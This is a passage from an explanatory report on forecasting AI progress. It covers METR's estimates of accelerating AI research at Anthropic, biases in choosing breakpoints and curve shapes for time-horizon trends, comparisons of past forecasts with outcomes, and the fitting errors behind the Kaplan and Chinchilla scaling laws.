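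The table shows how long the time horizon would take to reach one work-month under each of the main estimates. The calculation assumes that the horizon doubled every 4 months at the earlier pace and that its growth sped up by the same factor as the index's.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Wait for a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 8 months (5 to 12) |
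| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 8 months (5 to 10) |
| AECI, alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | 5 to 14 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 11 months |

The alternative methods give a wider range than the confidence interval, and their lowest estimate is close to no acceleration. A slope ratio also depends on its baseline period. METR acknowledged that unusually slow progress at Anthropic in the earlier period could have inflated the estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), whose author works at METR but not on this project, describes the baseline as the previous twelve months. That would leave out much of 2024 and could give a different ratio.

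According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure for all developers may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may come from large-scale reasoning training, a year later than at OpenAI, rather than from AI doing research. Each company sped up once, with OpenAI's best ECI scores starting to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's doing so only in late 2025.

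The industry's best score can accelerate even if every developer improves at a constant rate. Suppose one developer starts at 110 points and gains 10 a year, while another starts at 100 and gains 20. The best score rises by 10 points in the first year and by 20 a year after that, because the faster developer catches up after one year and then leads. Fitting a separate trend to each developer shows whether an apparent breakpoint is only a change of leader.

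Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. With public models alone, an analyst could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the slope, but that argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

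A trend can also have both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the blogger dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster slope started ten weeks later. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's main figure.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't settle whether this is right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information and said that the material could help other AI developers. METR's assessment still led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to bring their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

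In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). To compare Google DeepMind's pace with Anthropic's, a forecaster would have to score both companies' models on the same index, with the same breakpoint and the same rule for including unreleased models.

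### Correcting for the search for a breakpoint

If an analyst tries several breakpoints and reports the most striking one, the change in slope will tend to look too large and the evidence for it too strong. Plotting the luckiest of five models creates the same selection bias.

Suppose progress is steady, and a test for a change of slope gives a false alarm 5% of the time at any one breakpoint. If the tests were independent, testing three breakpoints would give at least one false alarm 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and testing ten would give at least one 40% of the time. In practice, the tests share most of their data, so the true rates are lower, but still above 5%. Repeating the search whenever a new model looks impressive adds more chances of a false alarm.

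A simulation can correct for the search:

1. Fit a single straight line to the data and measure the scatter around it.
2. Generate thousands of artificial data sets with the same release dates, the same line and similar scatter, so that none contains a real breakpoint.
3. Search each one for its best breakpoint, following the same rules as in the original analysis, and record how much the bend improves the fit.
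4. Count how many artificial data sets show an improvement at least as large as the real one. If 20% do, the evidence for a change is weak, whatever the ordinary test indicates.

If the original analysis kept only record-setters, the simulation should generate all the models and then apply the same filter.

A quicker correction is to penalise the fit for the extra freedom. Epoch AI chose between a straight line and a line with one breakpoint by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for a least-squares fit is

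n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. The analyst chooses the fit with the lower value. With 12 models and a breakpoint fixed in advance, the second slope adds one parameter, so it must reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 19% to be chosen. Estimating the breakpoint from the data adds another parameter and raises the required reduction to 34%. With so few points, these thresholds are only a rough guide.

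To guard against finding a break in the trend just by searching repeatedly, Anthropic recalculated its index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This tested whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The check helps distinguish an unusual result from the excitement that usually follows a new record, but it can't show whether a new slope will last.

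Later models are the best test of a bend in the trend, provided that the analyst fixes the breakpoint before seeing them. Anthropic's April analysis had already suggested a bend around Opus 4.5, so the models that followed Mythos Preview are fairer evidence than Mythos Preview itself. Opus 4.7 fell on the old line, but the stronger models in METR's assessment kept rising faster than the old trend. Together, these results make a real acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't show whether its pace has doubled or risen by about half.

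## Choosing the shape of the trend

After deciding which systems to plot, an analyst has to choose a curve to extend. The recent speed-up makes this harder because, over two or three years, a straight line that steepened once looks much like a curve that keeps getting steeper.

### The candidate curves

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the line bends upward, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. A hyperbolic curve bends so sharply that the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. An S-shaped curve (a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts out exponential, passes an inflection point where the horizon grows by the most hours per month, and levels off at a ceiling.

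The table applies one curve of each kind to the running example. All four start at 12 hours with a doubling time of 4 months. In the formulas, t is the time in years and n is the number of doublings so far.

| Shape | Formula | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours | Wait for 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | n = 3t | 15 months | 30 months | 57 months |
| Quadratic | n = 3t + t²/2 | 13 months | 22 months | 38 months |
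| Hyperbolic, infinite after 5 years | n = 15t/(5 − t) | 12 months | 20 months | 29 months |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 1,000 hours | (next section) | 16 months | never | never |

The choice of trend shape changes the forecast wait for a one-work-month horizon by at most four months, no more than halving today's horizon would. For a horizon of 250,000 hours (125 work-years), it changes the wait by more than two years, or the trend never reaches that horizon at all.

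### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

An S-curve with a ceiling of K hours has the formula

h = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the date of the inflection point and r is the early growth rate. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and h is close to

E = K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

This is plain exponential growth. The ceiling K and the inflection point m affect it only through the product K · e^(−rm), so doubling K and moving m one doubling time later gives the same early curve.

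Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives

h/E = 1 − h/K

When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. At half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, it is a factor of two below. METR's error bars are usually also a factor of two, so a single measurement can hardly reveal the bend before then, though several together might reveal it somewhat earlier.

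Estimating the ceiling from the same formula magnifies small errors. Suppose an analyst expects, based on older systems, that the next one will have a horizon of 12 hours. If the measured horizon is 11 hours, the implied ceiling is 132 hours. If it is 11.5 hours, the ceiling is 276 hours, and if it is 12, there is no ceiling.

METR doesn't fit S-curves, partly because of this sensitivity and partly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. In its 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. Growth could still plateau later, but evidence for a particular ceiling has to come from somewhere other than the early trend.

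### Moss's four trajectories

Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models to the same test runs, changing only the shape of the trend: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law (which can bend either way) and an S-curve. Moss then compared them using a logarithmic score, based on the probability each assigned to results left out of the fit. The best and worst scores were only about 6 points apart.

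| Trend | Average date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Average date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
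| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its shape were correct. The quadratic's average date for a 125-year horizon falls 18 months before the straight line's interval begins, so reporting only one row understates the uncertainty. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the range assumed before fitting, so the data were uninformative about it. The data were somewhat more informative about slowing, because the power law could have bent downward but bent upward when fitted.

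These results come from METR's newer suite, which leaves out the oldest models. Adding those models brought the four scores within about 3 points of each other, but also introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Kwa guessed in a comment that a straight line or a very slightly bent power law would best fit the whole period since 2019.

### Epoch's contest of eight curves

A forecaster can also judge curves by how well they would have predicted later models. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and the WeirdML index. It tested eight curves, where y is the measure:

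- a straight line, y = a + bt
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one breakpoint
- a line with a slight bend, y = a + t(b + c · ln t)
- a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct²
- a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1
- an exponential, y = a + b · e^(ct)
- a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

The test worked as follows:

1. Fit every curve to the earliest data only. For time horizons, this meant models up to January 2024.
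2. Predict the later models, and record the errors over the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Epoch chose six months in advance as its main yardstick.
3. Add one more observation to the data, refit and repeat.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves also did well. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best. Epoch tentatively suggests that this is because developers haven't focused their training on WeirdML's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

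The success of the two-line fit supports continuing to use a straight line. But the fit accounts for the acceleration by a change in training methods that had already happened, and forecasters can't use it to predict the next such change.

The comparison also included no S-shaped curve, and its smooth curves could bend only upward, so it was a poor test of whether a plateau is coming. Six-month errors can also do little to distinguish the steeper curves. In the running example, the straight, quadratic and hyperbolic curves are still within 0.2 doublings of each other after six months.

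### An inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. It fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and finds an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

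The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These figures only make sense if the horizons are in minutes, which would make the typical errors about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the S-curve because it minimises this error, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on models left out of its fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

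Their better argument concerns what produces the trend. They model the horizon as

γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

where "base" is the quality of the underlying model, "reasoning" is the contribution of reasoning training, and each follows its own S-curve. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a new technology can keep the total growing while an older one levels off. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves levels off after the last inflection point. On this view, exponential growth continues only if breakthroughs keep arriving, and no curve fitted to past horizons can settle whether they will.

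The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one placed around June 2025. The best models then were OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, so the ceiling was between three and four hours. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, although the lower bound of the interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. In February, it estimated Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the newer task suite, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large.

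METR's long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 7 months, also forecast poorly. Extended from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, it gives about 4 hours for February 2026, a third of what METR measured.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its projections stay close to METR's until July 2026 and level off only afterwards, so only results from the most recent AI models can distinguish the two. Newsroom America reported continued exponential growth in November, which is evidence against a plateau by mid-2026 on tasks that a computer can check. It is weaker evidence about work that requires judgement, where there is less of a trend to extrapolate.

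### How long to expect a trend to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists S-curves that forecasters announced too early and ranks the Wharton paper by Ge and colleagues first. The next two entries are official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that installations would level off, and United Nations forecasts of falling birth rates. Alexander selected these examples, and he also gives a counterexample, airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

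For airspeed, an engineer could have worked out the limit from the physics of the engines and an economist could have judged whether anyone would pay for the next generation. For a trend that nobody understands this well, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that is A years old has a chance of

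A/(A + t)

of lasting another t years. If the trend in AI began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

The rule's answer depends on the starting date, as the slope does. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which Epoch's analysis places at the arrival of reasoning models about two years ago. The rule then gives a 50% chance of another change within the next two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so the rule supports wide forecast intervals but not the expectation of a plateau.

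### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems overtaking human programmers in that year. Its authors supported the date with a forecasting model that gave about 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

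D(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = D(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

As n grows without limit, the total time approaches D/(1 − d). The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a D of 4.5 months. With d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The table shows how much depends on d, again starting from 12 hours with a first doubling of 4 months:

| Each doubling takes | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 250,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
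|---|---|---|---|
| the same time | 15 months | 57 months | never |
| 5% less time | 14 months | 42 months | after 80 months |
| 10% less time | 13 months | 31 months | after 40 months |

The three rows are almost indistinguishable over roughly the first four doublings. In January 2026, METR published Kwa's warning that there is little data on this parameter, yet it alone can move the date of the first fully automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

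Critics noticed that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With the same D and d, a system that starts with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon just as soon. The forecasters replied that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so D should be longer when the starting horizon is shorter. By this rule, a system that starts ten doublings lower, with a horizon of about one second, would have a first doubling time of 12.9 months and would take 129 months to reach an infinite horizon.

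That reply fixes the formula without adding evidence for it. Another three-parameter curve fitted METR's points equally well but predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the AI 2027 type of curve was infinite. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit. They also corrected several errors, which moved co-author Eli Lifland's median date in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. Nine months of that shift came from an error in how the model phased in AI's speed-up of research. The model applied this speed-up to every curve, so even its "exponential" option bent upward over calendar time.

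Jacob Hilton, a mathematician at the research organisation ARC, argued that forecasters should give a faster-than-exponential fit to the current measurements less than 5% weight. He attributed the steep recent trend to scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base, which has to slow once reinforcement learning makes up much of the total cost. He also argued on theoretical grounds that doubling the horizon should take about twice as much training compute, because the system learns half as often whether it has succeeded. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. Hilton still thinks faster growth is fairly likely eventually, if AI speeds up AI research, but he objects to inferring it from the existing data points.

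Lifland mostly agreed about the data, which he said hardly distinguish between the two hypotheses. His case for the bend is conceptual and has two parts.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI system better than people at everything would succeed on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential trend can't reach infinity in finite time. Kwa calls this a good argument. Hilton answered that no real system is perfectly reliable. A system that completes 99% of million-year tasks should complete fewer than 99% of ten-million-year tasks, so its success rate still falls as tasks get longer and its horizon stays finite. Lifland conceded that this was the main consideration against an infinite horizon, and that the answer may depend on how one defines success.

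The other part is that long projects repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and catching mistakes. Someone who has these skills needs to learn little more to go from a one-year project to a ten-year one. Cotra makes the related point that most projects that take months break down into pieces that take weeks, so AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to carry on indefinitely by dividing up the work. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Hilton has a similar doubt, because someone has to fit the pieces of a huge project together.

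This amounts to claiming that the conversion from human time to difficulty flattens for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the conversion is nearly straight above 30 minutes, which is evidence against a constant 10% saving on every doubling. Their finding provides little evidence about tasks of weeks or months, where Lifland expects most of the effect and METR's older suite had no tasks.

Mathematics may provide a test. Hilton quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who observed that the time humans need for the problems models could solve had grown about tenfold each year, reaching about 100 minutes with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown expected about 15 hours in 2026, too little for a Millennium Prize problem, and was surprised when models solved one so soon. Hilton writes that strong evidence of a break in the trend would count substantially against his argument.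 He wants a careful study first, because announced solutions are the successes among many attempts, whereas a time horizon describes the success rate on a whole class of problems. Epoch's mathematics index shows no matching acceleration.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Several forecasts are now old enough to check. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) revisits arguments that very fast progress could bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had just been measured at a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so growth was faster but not explosive. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months later.

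The curve on the chart that accompanied *AI 2027* was also too high. A reader of tdo's thread pointed out that it reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, when GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached only 1 hour 10 minutes in February. This is stronger evidence against that curve than against faster-than-exponential growth in general. The forecasters later found that a coding error had made it too steep in 2025, and the curve had never been an output of their model.

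Other forecasts were too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model measured by then, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon | Implied doubling time from Opus 4.5 |
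|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours | 5.6 months |
| Cotra's 80th percentile in January | 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| Cotra's revised guess in March | over 100 hours | under 3.0 months |

Cotra's January forecast missed because of the slope she chose, not the shape. She had started from the trend since 2019 and nudged it upward. A straight line at the pace since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, would have given 40 hours. Hilton had suggested forecasting one year ahead from the last year of data and five years ahead from the last five. With Greenblatt's doubling time of 135 days, that rule gives about 37 hours. Faisal's report that GPT-6 Astra could finish work-week tasks in November is close to that and lies between Cotra's two central guesses. The comparison is loose, because one side is a news report and the other is a figure for METR's older suite. Kinniment and colleagues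 warn in the title of their November update that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted early in 2026 that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reason that Hilton gave. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction also covers 2027.

A year or two of outcomes is enough to reject a forecast that gives definite numbers, such as a ceiling below four hours. It is rarely enough to choose between families of curves. The table counts the doublings that the four curves from the start of this section predict:

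| Shape | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Quadratic | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 2.9 | 5.2 |

If measurements can be off by one doubling in either direction, a single measurement after one year can't distinguish any of these curves from the straight line. A measurement after two years could distinguish both upward-bending curves, if the suite has tasks long enough to measure them. The S-curve would still be within the error bars, even though its horizon would already be at 45% of the ceiling.

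## The same choices in scaling laws

A trend over time combines the effects of everything developers changed between releases. A scaling law uses a model's size, training data or training compute (the number of calculations in the training run) instead of its release date, and usually covers only a family of models that one team trained in much the same way. Developers fit these laws to small, cheap models to plan expensive ones. As with trends over time, they have to decide what to count, which runs to include and which curve to extend. Several teams have refitted the best-known laws to measure how much each decision matters.

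### The formula

Most scaling laws predict a model's loss. For each token of a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log(p) over all the tokens, so lower is better. The standard formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens.

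E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents determine how fast these two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. With α = 0.35, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by 22%.

The exponents also determine the best way to spend a compute budget. Training takes about C = 6ND calculations, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

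αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This has to hold at every budget, so N^α and D^β grow in proportion, and the quantity with the smaller exponent has to grow faster. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and with 100 times as much compute, the model and the dataset should each be 10 times as large. If α is half of β, the model should be 22 times as large and the dataset less than 5 times as large.

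### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.50. Chinchilla, which they trained using this result, outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute. By then, Kaplan's result had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

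Two teams explained the gap in 2024. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song traced much of it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts. This hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters, and Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion.

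Pearce and Song generated artificial training runs from Hoffmann's formula, restricted them to Kaplan's range of model sizes, and left out the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs. They started close to Kaplan's set-up and changed one thing at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

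| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 47-fold |
| Counting the output layer | 0.706 | 26-fold |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 16-fold |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 14-fold |
| Tuned settings for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 10-fold |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token, and leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by up to 90%. During warm-up, the opening phase of training, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises to its full value. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models reached their best size-to-data balance before it ended. The last row covers tuning the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes per adjustment) and one other optimiser setting.

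Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to learning rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that decay had little effect, and they reproduced Hoffmann's exponent without it (last row).

The two explanations overlap but differ on how much counting matters. In Porian's sequence, counting accounts for 0.13 of the total change of 0.34, while Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it. Porian's larger experiment is probably the better guide to how much each factor contributes, because Pearce and Song's own models had fewer than 5 million parameters, a size at which embeddings matter most.

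Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. The fit in the first row had an R² of 0.999 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85, well above 0.5. The small models distorted the slope so regularly that the results still closely fit a scaling law.

### An optimiser that stopped too early

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data. Two methods implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The third, which fitted the full formula for loss, implied about 70.

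Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the third method. They did not have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They dropped five outliers and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β | Exponent for model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
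| Hoffmann's fit | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.46 | about 70 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.51 | about 20 |

One of the two faults in the published fit was that the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on D, the number of training tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rounding accounted for most of the visible misfit, but not for the advice to use 70 tokens per parameter.

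The other fault was in the fitting program, which searched for the constants that minimised the prediction error. It averaged the error over the training runs instead of adding it up. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it can make the program stop before getting close enough to it, because such programs stop once further steps bring too little improvement. Suppose a program stops when the slope of the error falls below 0.00001. With 400 runs, averaging divides every slope by 400, so the program stops where the slope of the summed error is still 0.004.

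Hoffmann's team confirmed this explanation to Besiroglu and colleagues. It also explains why the paper reported a confidence interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent, when an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs and the team had about 400. Each resampled fit had also stopped early, close to where it started, so the fits agreed with each other more closely than the data justified.

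The main advice survived because the other two methods did not depend on this program. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the results against several kinds of perturbation and also confirmed the original guidance. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the formula fits Chinchilla's data relatively poorly, with about six times the squared error of separate curves for each model size. Yet a neural network fitted to the same data gave a best split in fairly good agreement with the formula's, so the formula can apparently get the split right despite its poor fit.

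### One extrapolation with and without a floor

The floor E has little effect on the fitted curve within the range of the data, but a large effect on predictions beyond it. Suppose three models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, have losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.20, and we want to predict the loss at 10,000 units, 100 times the compute of the largest model.

With a floor, the part of the loss above E should shrink by the same factor at each step:

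(2.40 − E)/(2.70 − E) = (2.20 − E)/(2.40 − E)

This gives a floor of E = 1.80. The losses above the floor are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts this excess by a third. Two more tenfold increases leave an excess of 0.18, so the forecast loss is 1.98.

If the loss has no floor, its logarithm should fall in a straight line. The natural logarithms are 0.993, 0.875 and 0.788, and the best-fitting line through them drops by 0.102 per step.

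| Compute | Measured loss | Law with a floor | Law without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| 10,000 | – | 1.98 | 1.78 |

Both laws match the data to within about 1%, but at 10,000 units the law without a floor predicts a loss below the other law's floor. The laws differ more in how much compute they predict a given loss will require. To reach a loss of 2.0, a developer would need 51 times the largest run's compute under the law with a floor, but 8 times under the law without one. If training compute grew fourfold a year, reaching those levels would take almost three years and one and a half years, respectively.

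Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss against compute without a floor and got an exponent of 0.057. Hoffmann's formula includes a floor and gives 0.178 with the refitted constants. Pearce and Song attribute the difference to the missing floor, the small models and the way parameters were counted. The exponent in the example also rises, from 0.04 without a floor to 0.18 with one.

Including a floor creates a different problem, because the data determine it poorly. A 0.4% error in one measurement can halve the estimated compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0, or more than triple it. If the middle loss were 2.41 instead of 2.40, E would be 1.65, and reaching 2.0 would take 25 times the largest run's compute. If the middle loss were 2.39, E would be 1.90, and reaching 2.0 would take about 170 times the largest run's compute.

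### What the papers left out

Readers can catch such problems only if a paper describes its fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted how many gave the details needed to reproduce their results.

| Detail | Papers that gave it | Papers that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Training set-up | 40 | 11 |
| Definitions of the variables, such as which parameters count | 36 | 15 |
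| How they evaluated the models | 29 | 22 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 | 23 |
| Analysis code | 19 | 32 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 | 34 |

Most of the papers also did not meaningfully test their law, for example by predicting a larger model's performance. Of those that reported the number of data points, most had fewer than 50.

Li and colleagues then varied these choices on three sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and every choice affected the fit. The estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on which runs they kept. For large budgets, it was below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. The choice of error measure mattered somewhat less than most other choices, but it still led to a wide range of recommendations.

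Their checklist asks for four groups of details:

1. **The law.** Its formula, variables and free parameters, where the formula comes from, and what it assumes about how the variables interact.
2. **Training.** The number and sizes of the models, the data and any repetition of it, how the team counted parameters and compute, and how it chose settings such as the learning rate.
3. **Data collection.** Which saved versions of each model enter the fit, the evaluation metric and data set, and any smoothing, interpolation or rescaling of the results.
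4. **Fitting.** The error measure, the algorithm with its settings and starting values, any runs left out, and how the team checked the law.

Items 2 and 4 would have covered the faults in Kaplan's and Hoffmann's fits.

### How laws are fitted now

Two of Hoffmann's methods remain standard. One fits the full formula to the logarithm of the loss, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. The program runs the fit from thousands of starting guesses and keeps the best result.

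In the other method, a team trains models of several sizes at each compute budget. For each budget, the team plots loss against the logarithm of size and fits a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best size. A line through these best sizes gives the exponent, so the team doesn't need to fit the full formula. DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and many others have used this method.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the parabola method is biased even on perfect data. The true curve is lopsided unless α equals β, so the bottom of the parabola is slightly off. If the tested sizes are centred on the best one, the error is the same percentage at every budget, so it changes the estimated best size but not how fast that size grows with budget. With Chinchilla's exponents and sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the error is 4%.

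On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave a recommended number of training tokens about 60% higher than the full formula did. Most of the discrepancy came from compute budgets where the tested model sizes weren't centred on the best size, or where the curve was too flat to locate its lowest point. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, following the recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The waste is small relative to the 60% error because loss changes little near the best split of compute between model size and training tokens.

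Czech and colleagues recommend a simpler way to fit the full formula. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives E, A and B directly, so the program only has to search over α and β and can try every combination on a fine grid. This works when the fit measures errors in the loss itself, but not directly with the usual measure, which uses logarithms.

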